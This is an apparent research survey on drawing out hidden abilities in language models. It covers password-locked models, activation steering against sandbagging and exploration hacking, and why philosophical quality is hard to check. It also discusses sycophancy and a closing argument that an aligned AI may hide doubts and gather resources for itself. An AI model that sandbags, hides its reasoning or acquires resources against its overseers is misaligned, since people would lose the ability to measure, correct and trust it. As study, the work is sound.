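### Fine-tuning on correct answers

When answers can be checked, the tester fine-tunes the model on questions paired with correct answers, or trains it using a program that scores its attempts. Either method might teach the model a new ability instead of drawing out one it already had, and the tester can't tell which happened just by counting the training examples.

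Two recent papers suggest better measures. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters out of a model's billions. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred numbers can't hold much knowledge of arithmetic or science, so the training must mostly have given the model access to knowledge it already had.

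*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much information a model learns in fine-tuning that helps it answer new questions. This quantity is called excess description length, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops its theory. Drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example recovered much of the model's best performance.

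This helps with the case of ten examples against ten thousand. The comparison depends on how much the model had to learn from the examples, and ten thousand that all make the same simple point may contain very little information. Some cases will still be borderline, but a tester can at least say where each one falls.

### The Elicitation Game

To find out whether a method recovers all of a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* introduced a way to make one by training a model to perform well only when its prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password measures its hidden ability, and researchers test whether the method can reach that score without the password.

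In *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a hardened kind built to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which alters the numbers a model computes internally, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked on the hardened kind. Combining methods seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

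Niyigaba and colleagues later tried several methods on the models from the Game. They also added one of their own. It identifies the attention heads (components that carry information between different parts of the text) whose coordination with related heads drops most when a model is withholding its ability, then trains a small adjustment to those heads on correct answers. The percentages of questions that each model answered correctly were as follows:

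| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Hardened, base | Hardened, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

The success of prompting on the ordinary locked models agrees with the Game. On the hardened base model, success depended entirely on the prompt. The poor results for fine-tuning on the locked models are harder to reconcile with the Game's advice. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few correct examples, and the results varied a lot between runs. The 28.2% is an average with a standard deviation of 17 points. Another group got nearly complete recovery by fine-tuning its own locked models, as described below. A report that fine-tuning had no effect therefore means little without the number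 of examples and the spread between runs.

### Intervening on activations

The Game's verdict on activation steering has not held up well. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that the earlier attempts used the wrong kind of edit. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes a text, and we can think of them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their method works in four steps:

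1. Record the activations in about 40 pairs of cases. The model shows its ability in one member of each pair and withholds it in the other.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction v, scaled to length 1, that leads from withholding to honest performance.
3. Measure how far along v the honest activations lie on average. Call this t*.
4. When the model is withholding, move its activations h to the honest position along v and leave everything else about them alone:

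h_new = h − (h·v)v + t*v

Here h·v is the current position along v, which the formula replaces with t*. Le and colleagues do this at five layers, which they choose by how closely the edited model's answers match its honest ones.

Setting the position works better than nudging it because the hidden ability comes back all at once. In one small model, the activations were at −28 when the model was withholding its ability and at +68 when it was honest. As Le and colleagues moved the position from −28 towards +68, the score stayed flat for more than half of the distance and then jumped. Moving the position to zero, which is less than a third of the distance, recovered only 26% of the lost performance.

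Recovery is the share of the gap between a model's score without the password (0%) and its score with it (100%). On multiple-choice questions, the edit recovered 94% to 101% across eleven locked models, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On three of the Game's own locked models, the edit recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. Apart from the 44% result, this overturns the claim that steering fails on ordinary locked models. The edit also recovered nearly all of the hidden coding ability in three models that specialise in code, but only 39% in a general-purpose model.

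The edit failed on hardened models. It left those that Le and colleagues built slightly worse off, with a recovery of −11%. The Game's hardened model seemed to recover 89% when they looked only at which answer letter it favoured. When they let it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and genuine recovery was 35%. Checking only the answer letter can make an ability seem to have returned when the model can't write a sensible paragraph. Le and colleagues did not test open-ended writing tasks.

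The direction v depends little on the subject of the questions. A direction found using school science questions also recovered withheld knowledge of hazardous biology. But v does depend on how the model came to withhold its ability. A direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered about 0% in a model that had learned to underperform through training. The tester therefore needs examples of honest performance from a model that is withholding in the same way. Two to five pairs are enough, but if a model never shows the ability, there may be none to collect.

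The method also requires access to the model's weights (its parameters). *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out, about similar edits, that anyone with that access can already draw out hidden ability by fine-tuning. The advantages of editing activations are that it takes little compute and shows where in the model the withholding happens.

All these models hide an ability because somebody made them do so. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with ordinary models. In a pilot, they amplified the neurons most active for each subject in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The overall score rose from 31.6% to 32.9%, but the philosophy score fell from 33.7% to 28.7%. That is a drop from 34 to 29 correct answers out of 101, which could easily be chance. They then trained a small add-on to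 decide which neurons to amplify for each question, rewarding it for correct answers. This raised the MMLU-Pro scores of seven models by 1 to 7 percentage points.

In the eleven locked models, the gaps ranged from 77 to 98 points. An improvement of a few points may mean that ordinary models have little hidden ability on such exams, or that amplifying neurons reaches it poorly. Either way, recovering nearly all of a password-locked model's hidden ability is no reason to expect a similar improvement in a model that nobody has locked.

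### When failure is evidence of inability

Suppose we have tried all of this and the model still can't do the task. Redwood Research sets out what has to be true before such a failure puts an upper limit on what the model can do. For fine-tuning, there are three conditions:

- If the model underperforms on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks, so that training has something to correct.
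- Underperforming costs the model something in training, because the answers it gives get lower scores than the answers it could have given.
- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

Programming comes close to meeting all three conditions. If a model trains on plenty of examples of the same kind as the test problems, with a program checking every solution, and still fails, it very probably lacks the ability, at least for problems of that kind.

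The first condition can fail when the tasks are few or different from each other. In Redwood's example, a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, one of which is colluding with another AI. If the model sandbagged only on collusion, the training would have no sandbagging to correct, so failing the collusion test wouldn't show that the model can't collude.

The second fails when the people who supply the training signal aren't good enough. If human graders can't tell the model's best work from its second best, the model loses nothing by giving the second best. Training may even teach it to exploit the graders' mistakes. Demonstrations have a similar problem if the model could do better than the people who write them, or could do better by working in a way no person would. For example, agents that check their score eight times as often as people do might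 get worse if they learned to imitate people.

As for the third, there may be too few examples to change the behaviour. Reinforcement learning also can't reward the best strategy if the model never tries it. Researchers call it "exploration hacking" when a model avoids good strategies on purpose. People can tell the model to use a promising strategy they know of, but not one that nobody has thought of.

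Redwood Research worries more about these mundane failures than about a model deliberately interfering with its own training. That seems sensible, particularly outside safety testing, where a model usually has no reason to hide anything but can still fail in these mundane ways.

There are also reasons to doubt that a model could sandbag unnoticed. If it underperforms on only a few tasks, those results will look odd beside the rest. If it underperforms on many, developers trying to improve it will probably train the behaviour away. But this reasoning assumes that people know roughly how well the model should do, since otherwise a poor result wouldn't stand out.

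Password experiments provide some evidence that elicitation works, but they can only show that a method recovers performance up to a level someone has already seen. If a model has an ability that has never appeared under any conditions, there is no password score to compare with. Models that learn to sandbag on their own may also do so by a different mechanism from models that researchers trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their tests had clear correct answers and did not include open-ended tasks, where sandbagging may be harder to detect.

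How much a failure to elicit an ability shows also depends on the effort behind the attempt. If a hundred full-time specialists can't get a model to do something dangerous, a lone attacker using the same published methods probably can't either, but the whole research community might succeed as methods improve.

### Where the correct answers come in

Every method here uses correct answers, either as labels on individual questions or inside an automatic scorer. Fine-tuning trains on them, worked examples put them in the prompt, and repeated sampling needs a checker that can recognise them. Rewriting a prompt or switching on a memory setting doesn't require an answer key, but OpenAI knew that its two settings had helped because the games produce a score.

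The reliance on correct answers is easier to overlook in methods that edit activations. Le and colleagues call their method label-free, and it finds its direction without an answer key. But it still needs cases in which the model performs honestly, and they needed the correct answers to establish that they had recovered 94% of the gap. *Activation Flow* (2026) does not require honest cases, but it uses correct labels to construct the activations it needs.

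*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks like an exception. It fine-tunes models without human labels and reports results that match or exceed those from human supervision. The tasks include some without clear answers, such as training a general-purpose assistant. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes improve without an answer key. But showing that one method matches another still requires scoring both against a common standard. An earlier method in the same line of work relies only on whether a model's answers are logically consistent, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

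## Why philosophy lacks the checks that elicitation relies on

When a new prompt raises a model's score on a maths exam, the model has got more answers right. When a new prompt makes a model's essay on free will seem better, all we know so far is that it seems better. The central argument for treating philosophy as a special case starts from this difference:

1. To draw out an ability, people need a signal that separates better answers from worse ones.
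2. In philosophy, the available signal is what judges find plausible.
3. Plausibility and quality can come apart.
4. So when a model's answers score better, nobody can tell whether its philosophy has improved.

Plausibility here means how convincing an answer seems to a judge, whether or not it is right or well reasoned. The judge may be a person or another model.

The conclusion is too strong. A better score is some evidence of better philosophy, but nobody knows how much, because nobody can properly measure how often the judge is wrong.

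### Improving an answer without a signal

A prompt can draw out an ability without any signal. A user who tells a model to attack the weakest premise of an argument might get its best work on the first try, but wouldn't know that it was the best, or that another prompt would have done worse. People need the signal mainly to confirm an improvement and to choose between methods. In the sandbagging experiments, worked examples helped one model and hurt another, and researchers needed the scores to tell which was which.

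Some faults, such as an answer that stops halfway through, are also visible without judging the philosophy. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models rated critiques of arguments in responses of at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Most of Qwen3.8-27B's responses reached the limit in the middle of their reasoning, so the researchers ran the model again on a smaller set of critiques with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

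Anyone can check whether a model has misquoted the argument it is criticising, invented a reference or contradicted itself. These checks catch bad work, but a dull and accurate summary of the literature would pass all of them. Someone has to judge the arguments to tell such a summary apart from a penetrating criticism.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, especially when the rater can see the debate they belong to. They also think it sometimes helps to rate one quality at a time, such as how central an objection is to the view it attacks.

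Besides his objection to Alice's utilitarianism about infinite amounts of good, Bob could bring up trolley cases, in which our view of an act seems to depend on more than its consequences. Cooper and colleagues consider the trolley objection more central than the one about infinity, but it will always rely on intuition, whereas Bob can easily make the infinity objection very hard to dispute. Alice could agree with all of this and remain a utilitarian.

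Cooper and colleagues admit that their view is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few of the big debates, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

But ratings of arguments still come from judges. In the test with the token limit, a model's score was its average distance from one person's ratings of the same critiques. The overall rating made up half of the weight, and more specific qualities such as strength, centrality and correctness usually made up the rest. If a model noticed a flaw that this person had missed, its score would get worse. Such a score can show that a model is approaching the rater's level, but not that it has passed it.

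Cooper and colleagues took precautions against such mistakes when they built their dataset. When raters disagreed strongly, they discussed the case and could add a new rating if they had overlooked something. The main rater also reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest model judges. These steps probably improved the ratings, but they work by changing what a rater finds plausible.

Judges are most trustworthy, though, on mistakes that are obvious to the person who made them once someone points them out. Most people who accept the critique that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief contains an "ought" will see that they missed something once we point out that the premise only reports the belief. Nobody has found a similar way to show either one-boxers or two-boxers in Newcomb's problem that they are wrong.

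Even perfect ratings of individual arguments wouldn't be enough. Cooper and colleagues also hold that rating arguments helps people make progress on conclusions, but their evidence, that people typically reach philosophical conclusions by considering arguments, is weak. A model might rate every objection to utilitarianism correctly and still be very bad at judging what the objections show together.

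### Convincing mistakes

The Aunt Dahlia critique also fooled Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model gave it an overall score of 0.9 out of 1, while the human raters gave it almost nothing. The model worked through the rubric in order and even noted that the premise is grammatically a description, but then concluded that the premise covertly introduces an "ought" through the content of the belief, and that the critique was excellent.

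This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, so we shouldn't take its size as typical. But Cooper and colleagues think it happened in a fairly typical way, with the model reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. The critique might have misled the model because it is short and clear, and resembles a well-known point about the gap between "is" and "ought".

A mistake like this is easy to correct. Wei Dai worries about a kind that may not be. In the forum discussion about training AIs to sound plausible, the commenter who had raised the idea asked how else anyone would train them. The commenter thought that most of the alternatives came to much the same thing:

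- Developers could train an AI to imitate human philosophers, but what people write already depends to some extent on what people find plausible.
- They could train it on questions where people are confident of the answer and hope that it generalises. It would still be learning to give answers that people think are very likely to be right.
- They could reward answers that pass consistency checks, but consistency is just one particular kind of plausibility.

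The commenter argued that everything ultimately optimises for something like "how good do you think it is". People do this in their own heads when they keep only the ideas that seem good.

Dai replied that people who start out philosophically confused can come to find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take. His examples were analytic philosophy, continental philosophy (the tradition that includes Derrida) and non-Western philosophies. If developers train an AI directly for plausibility, it may adopt whatever views its judges happen to arrive at, with little assurance that those views are true.

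He proposed using plausibility only as a test. Developers would train the AI some other way, have an independent reason to expect it to be good at philosophy, and treat implausible answers as a sign that something had gone wrong. A school does something similar when it keeps exam questions from teachers, because an exam reveals gaps better if nobody has taught to it.

The commenter is right that every thinker has to rely on plausibility, but Dai's distinction is still useful. Training an AI on a judge's ratings is a search for whatever the judge will accept, whereas a person who drops a bad idea isn't usually trying to get past their own judgement. The commenter partly conceded this. The part of a person that has ideas and the part that judges them are about equally capable, and the commenter thought that closing the gap in capability between an AI and its judge would solve some of the central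 difficulties.

Dai's plan is hard to stick to, however. If developers train ten models without regard to plausibility and then keep the one that sounds best, they are optimising for plausibility again. They would also need the independent reason to expect competence. Dai would ideally get that reason from an understanding of what philosophy is and how it works, which nobody has.

### Fifty answers and a fallible judge

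A small calculation shows how much an unreliable judge matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to a philosophical question are good, and that we draw 50 of them. The chance that at least one is good is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

With a perfect checker, then, we would find a good answer 92% of the time. Now replace the checker with a judge who accepts 90% of good answers but also 30% of bad ones. The shares of all answers that the judge accepts are

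good and accepted: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

bad and accepted: 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285

share of accepted answers that are good: 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.285) ≈ 0.14

The judge accepts 16 or 17 of the 50 answers on average, and only about two of those are good. An accepted answer picked at random has a 14% chance of being good, which is nearly three times the chance when picking from all 50, but far below 92%.

Drawing more answers doesn't help. With 500 samples, a perfect checker would almost certainly find a good answer, but an answer that our judge accepted would still have only a 14% chance of being good. Making the judge better at recognising good work doesn't help much either. A judge who accepted every good answer, and still 30% of the bad ones, would raise the figure only to 15%, because bad answers outnumber good ones by 19 to 1. For half of the accepted answers to be good, the judge would have to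 accept fewer than 5% of the bad ones.

Adding judges can help a lot. If we keep only the answers that two such judges accept, and their mistakes are independent, 32% of those answers are good. With three judges, 59% are good. But if all three accept the same bad answers, the second and third remove none of the bad answers that the first accepted. Three philosophers who trained in the same tradition, or three copies of the same model, may well make the same mistakes.

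In the same example, a better score is ambiguous. At the start, the judge accepts 33% of the model's answers. Suppose that after some training the judge accepts 48%. The model may have improved a lot, with the share of good answers rising from 5% to 30%. Or the share may still be 5%, and the judge now accepts about 46% of the bad answers because they have become more convincing.

Bad answers that impress a judge are not hard to find. When collecting critiques for their dataset, Cooper and colleagues had models write a large number and had some of their best model judges rate them. Some of the highly rated critiques deserved their ratings and others did not, and the dataset includes examples of both.

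### What people know without checking

If we could learn nothing about quality from a score, it would be hard to see how people learned any philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know plenty of things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they have receded out of sight and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. Philosophers also know that logical positivism is false, though serious philosophers once believed it. It held that a statement means something only if it is true by definition or observation could confirm it.

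Evolution made people clever for reasons other than philosophical knowledge, and some philosophical ability came with that. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people deliberately trying to build philosophically competent AIs should be able to do at least as well.

Someone might answer that moral truths are facts about what we would value on reflection, which would explain why people have some insight into them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this couldn't explain how anyone knows whether God exists or which theory of time is correct. And if moral truths were facts about our own attitudes, an AI should find them easier to discover.

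Some of the examples are better evidence than others. Nobody seriously disputes the one about the stars, but philosophers disagree about another, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is a third. Other philosophers say a half, so at least one side is wrong about what it knows.

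Logical positivism is a better case. One standard objection is that it fails its own test, since it is neither true by definition nor confirmable by observation. People who once accepted positivism could follow this objection and give positivism up. So judges can sometimes correct themselves without an answer key, which counts against the idea that what a person finds plausible merely reflects the path their thinking has taken.

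People also seem able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, a British philosopher whose work many people recognise as very good although they couldn't have written it. If this holds generally, judges can recognise improvements in a model that already reasons better than they do.

This seems true, but it may not carry over to a new argument from an unknown source. Readers come to Parfit after other philosophers have spent decades looking for his mistakes, and an argument that a model has just written hasn't had that scrutiny. If Dai is right that most professional philosophers get Newcomb's problem wrong, even experts can fail to recognise better reasoning after decades of discussion.

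Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that, at some level of ability, people may stop being able to recognise work better than their own. The ideal Kantian philosopher may also be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case ever better reasoning would lead in several directions and never settle on the truth. Bentham's Bulldog gives perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

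So a judge's approval is evidence. In the illustration, it raised the chance that an answer was good from 5% to 14%, but we could only work that out because we had made up the judge's error rates. To measure how often a real judge accepts bad answers, someone has to know which answers are bad. This is easy for programming problems. In philosophy, we could test a judge on mistakes that everyone recognises, such as the one about Aunt Dahlia, but we would then have to assume that the judge does about as well on subtler mistakes, which are presumably where judges do worst.

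### Explaining a poor answer

Suppose we ask a model to criticise an argument about personal identity and the answer looks weak. There are four possible explanations, and different evidence would point to each:

- The model lacks the ability. In that case, other prompts, more room to reason and light training should all fail, and they should fail on many questions.
- The model has the ability, and the test has not drawn it out. Some change in the prompt or the settings should then improve the answer, and the improvement should carry over to other topics. Qwen3.8-27B's unfinished responses couldn't show what it was able to do until it had room to complete them.
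- The judge is mistaken. The judge may change the rating when someone points out something in the answer. Other judges, who disagree with each other about personal identity, may all think the answer is good.
- There is no fact of the matter. Well-informed judges should keep disagreeing after they have cleared up every misunderstanding, and new arguments should move neither side.

The last of these is the hardest to establish, because judges would also keep disagreeing if there were an answer but it was very difficult to find. Another participant on the forum suggested that Dai might be confusing uncertainty about a problem that has an objective solution with indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel the same to a judge, but more enquiry could help with uncertainty, whereas a judge who is undecided between two ways of reasoning, neither of which is correct, eventually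 has to choose. A more radical suggestion on the forum was that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences.

Most of these tests also depend on the judge. A two-boxer judging a model that argues carefully for one-boxing may reject good answers to a hundred prompts and wrongly conclude that the model can't reason about decisions. Before drawing any conclusion about the model, it makes sense to have the judge rate answers that philosophers on both sides of the dispute consider excellent. If the judge marks those down, low marks from that judge are weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

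The explanations can also be true together. A prompt may draw out only part of an ability, and the judge may then miss some of that part.

### Explaining an answer that looks good

When an answer looks good, the model may have reasoned well, and could do so again, or it may have repeated a good objection from its training text without understanding it. To tell which, we can change the argument so that the objection no longer applies, as in Alice's case, and see whether the model still raises it.

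A third possibility is that the answer is bad and the judge was fooled. We could show the judge the strongest reply to the answer, or restate the answer plainly without its confident style, and see whether the judge still rates it highly. But a clever reply might also persuade the judge to lower a correct rating. Finally, there may be no fact of the matter, and the answer may suit the judge's own school of philosophy. Judges from another school would then probably rate it lower, but their own blind spots could also lead them to do so.

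In practice, people are less likely to question an impressive answer, or to try another prompt after getting one. When Dai was writing, hardly anyone trusted AIs to do philosophy, because they were so obviously bad at it. He worries that if they then seemed to improve more than they really had, many more people might trust them and could be hard to dissuade.

Dai worries that an AI could be bad at philosophy without it showing. Someone who debated this with Dai thought such incompetence should be easy to notice, since people wouldn't employ AIs as mathematicians if the AIs weren't good at maths, and wouldn't hand power to AIs they knew to be incompetent. That seems right when incompetence is obvious, as it can be in maths, where a mathematician can check an AI's proof. The same person found it more plausible that philosophy might be hard to evaluate, but saw this as part of a general problem.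 An AI trained on human approval has an incentive to produce work that merely looks good, in economic policy as much as in philosophy.

### Comparison with other evaluations

Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. The costs of a mistake are one way in which evaluating philosophy differs from other kinds of evaluation, and there are several more. The table compares it with testing a model's general capability and with testing whether it is safe:

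| | Capability evaluation | Safety evaluation | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A correct result, such as code that passes its tests | Finding out whether the model can or would do something dangerous | An argument that is relevant, well reasoned and important |
| Who can check it | A program, or anyone with the answers | Programs and specialists, though some harms are too dangerous to try out | Judges, who may disagree about what a good argument is |
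| When feedback arrives | Usually at once | During the test, and later from incidents after release | Objections may arrive over decades, and a verdict on the conclusion may never arrive |
| Cost of missing a real ability | People get less use out of the model | Developers may release a dangerous model | People go without good advice |
| Cost of crediting an absent ability | The model fails at its work, usually in plain sight | Developers take precautions they didn't need | People may follow bad reasoning and not find out |

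In safety evaluation, missing a dangerous ability is usually a worse mistake than reporting one the model lacks, so evaluators have good reason to try everything and to take a single success seriously. For philosophy, crediting a model with an ability it lacks is usually worse, at least if people intend to rely on its advice. One brilliant argument in a hundred attempts then gives them little reason to trust the next one.

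Most philosophical mistakes do little harm. Carlsmith remarks that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to everyday questions about honesty, and life goes on. Dai's contrast with economic policy is therefore fair for a few questions, such as what an AI should count as manipulation, but not for philosophy in general.

The difference in feedback is harder to dismiss. People in other fields also have to judge arguments before they can check the conclusions. Carlsmith compares philosophy with forecasting and with safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is safe to develop or use a particular AI system. Nobody in 2025 could easily check the predictions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and the only way to test an argument that some future model won't kill everyone is to see whether it does. But we can grade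 forecasts that cover a shorter period or that people made longer ago, and we can examine how well safety cases held up for systems where less was at stake.

Carlsmith thinks that we never get this kind of feedback in philosophy, especially in ethics. We can observe that philosophers have changed their minds or reached a consensus, but that doesn't settle whether the consensus is right.

Carlsmith also suggests that human philosophy may depend more on peculiarities of human beings than reasoning about safety does. An alien species would probably argue about whether a new technology is safe in much the same way we do, because some ways of arguing lead to better predictions. If philosophy is different, a model might learn good reasoning about safety as a by-product of its other training, but have no similar reason to reason about ethics as people would. Carlsmith isn't sure that this makes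 philosophical ability harder to draw out.

The workarounds in forecasting also rest on the assumption that people who predict well one year ahead will predict well twenty years ahead. We could make a similar assumption about philosophy. Carlsmith suggests that much of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear reasoning in general, with some help from habits that have worked in fields with correct answers, such as preferring simpler theories. A model that reasons well in those fields might then reason well about free will. But we could not check this assumption by waiting, as forecasters can by comparing their twenty-year predictions with what happened.

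## Why a capable model may not give its best philosophy

A model that can reason well about free will may still give a worse answer than it could when someone asks about it. Carlsmith separates the capability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it, and he expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default. His argument is almost true by definition, since a superintelligence is better than people at everything, including philosophy. If it faced a new dilemma about manipulation, it would know how humans would extend their ethics to that case, probably better than humans do. It might not act on that knowledge, so Carlsmith treats disposition as the main difficulty.

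### Whether the ability comes by itself

The argument from definition applies only to superintelligence. A model could be far better than people at programming and biology for years before it was any good at philosophy. Carlsmith concedes that the timing might matter quite a bit. People will want help with safety from models that fall well short of superintelligence, and at that stage skills may carry over less from one field to another. Philosophy might then need its own training data and a lot of work.

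One participant in a forum discussion saw signs of a lag in o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It was far better than its predecessor in subjects like calculus and chemistry, but worse at personal writing. The suggested explanation was that developers can train a model on those of its chains of reasoning that reach the correct answer, but can't do this where no answer is clearly correct. The participant gave a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, assuming it was already trying to do what people wanted. "Competent" meant only that its bad philosophy wouldn't cause a permanent catastrophe. Results from o1 are out of date, but the explanation would apply to any model trained in this way.

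In reply, another participant distinguished weak from strong philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can yet reach, such as whether a new kind of AI system would do something terrible. Developers can test it on simplified problems whose answers they know, and it is useful for many tasks, so it will probably arrive before superintelligence. Strong competence also covers metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The participant was a little more optimistic that strong competence would follow from weak, but still pretty worried that it wouldn't.

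That prediction seems more useful than a single date for "philosophy". It suggests that a model might be good at finding holes in a safety argument but still poor at metaethics. Dai also raises the possibility that machine learning has particular trouble with philosophy. If he is right that bad philosophy may go unnoticed, people could think that philosophical competence had arrived by default when it hadn't.

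### What makes philosophy "human-like"

Carlsmith aims for "human-like" philosophy because he doubts that there is always one correct way to extend a concept. Ethics is his clearest example, but he suspects that the same is true in other areas. For instance, there may be no true answer to whether we should keep an old concept when science changes our picture of the world. When physicists described tables as mostly empty space, most people went on calling them solid. They could have concluded instead that nothing is solid, and it isn't obvious that either choice would have been a mistake.

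If that is right, teaching a model philosophy is partly like bringing someone up in a culture. Able reasoners might all agree on mathematics but still disagree about how much weight to give an intuition when it conflicts with an elegant principle. A very capable model could then do many kinds of philosophy equally well, and its training would determine which kind a user gets.

An AI's concepts and philosophical method needn't match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept close to honesty, and extends it using "schmilosophy", a method close to ours. It might still behave honestly in every case that matters, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest. But he thinks borderline cases require a closer match, and cases like manipulation are both borderline and important.

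Checking whether an objection applies seems to depend much less on being human than deciding which intuitions to give up. If Alice restricts her claim to finite cases, for example, an alien could see as well as we can that Bob's objection about infinity no longer applies. So we can't excuse a model that gets such checks wrong by saying it is doing a different kind of philosophy.

### Pleasing, convincing and imitating

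Training rewards several things other than good philosophy, starting with imitation of the pretraining text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives an idea of how far a pretrained model's default answers can fall short of its ability. It tested a 70-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, the model was often no better than chance at telling true answers from false ones. After fine-tuning on labels it had produced itself, it was right 90.9% of the time. Repeating popular errors may explain some of the gap, but a model that only continues text may also have failed to understand the task. The questions have known answers, so the result doesn't show whether a similar gap exists for arguments about free will.

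Fine-tuning on people's ratings can also cause sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because people tend to like agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures this tendency separately from ability. The researchers keep only the multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly even when the options are swapped, then measure how often it gets those questions wrong after someone states a wrong opinion. All three models they tested did so more often when the opinion came up over several rounds of conversation than when it came up in one.

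Reward for pleasing people can't be the whole explanation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used models that had only been pretrained. They tried several ways of getting a small model to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt included a character agreeing with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Perhaps the model had already learned from ordinary text that people tend to agree with things that are true.

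Some research on sycophancy concerns moral questions. *SWAY* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which sycophantic responses changed users' moral decisions, even when the models claimed to be reasoning neutrally. These findings are a reason to worry about the users, but they don't show how much better the models' moral reasoning could have been.

To measure that, we need a definition that works without an answer key. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers one with three conditions:

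- The user gives a cue that invites agreement, such as stating a view, claiming expertise or pushing back.
- The response moves towards the cue.
- In doing so, it gives up independent judgement.

The definition doesn't require the response to contain a factual error, so in principle it covers philosophy, but its third condition is hard to apply there. A good philosopher drops an objection if Alice replies that she only meant finite cases, but mostly doesn't if she replies that she is a professor. If she says that most decision theorists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, moving a little towards their view could be sensible deference or sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often have trouble telling sycophancy apart from related behaviour. It also points out that current studies don't check whether people perceive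 the responses as sycophantic.

A partial solution is to hold the argument fixed and change only how the user presents it. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studies how tag questions like the one in its title affect 106 models. We could do the same with a critique of approval voting, presenting it to a model once as the user's own work and once as a rival's. If the model's ratings differ a lot, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right rating. Passing this test proves less, since a model could give everyone the same bad assessment.

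A model could also learn to be convincing without agreeing with anyone. Dai worries that a model might learn good philosophy in pretraining and then lose it in fine-tuning, which would favour arguments that look good to the user. Canavan and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. This is what Dai fears, but the researchers could detect it only because they could check accuracy separately.

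### Whether alignment training suppresses doubt

Developers also train models to be safe and to stay under human control. Dai argues that this could damage a model's philosophy, in roughly the following way:

1. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain about it.
2. On some plausible metaethical views, an AI shouldn't simply do what humans want. If there is an objective morality, the AI should perhaps follow it where humans get it wrong. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach on reflection, an AI's real values may differ from ours.
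3. A competent AI would therefore have some doubt about whether it is right to be aligned with humans.
4. Alignment training penalises such doubt, so it may suppress or distort the reasoning that leads to it.

Dai suggests several ways this might show up. A model might adopt a strong form of anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral truths, because that fits best with being sure that obedience is not a mistake. It might profess uncertainty about metaethics but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts and learn to hide them. He thinks a morally uncertain person should gather generally useful resources and keep options open until moral philosophy is better developed, and by the same reasoning an uncertain AI should do this for itself. Developers have an obvious reason to train that conclusion away. Dai said he was still unsure how much weight to give the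 argument.

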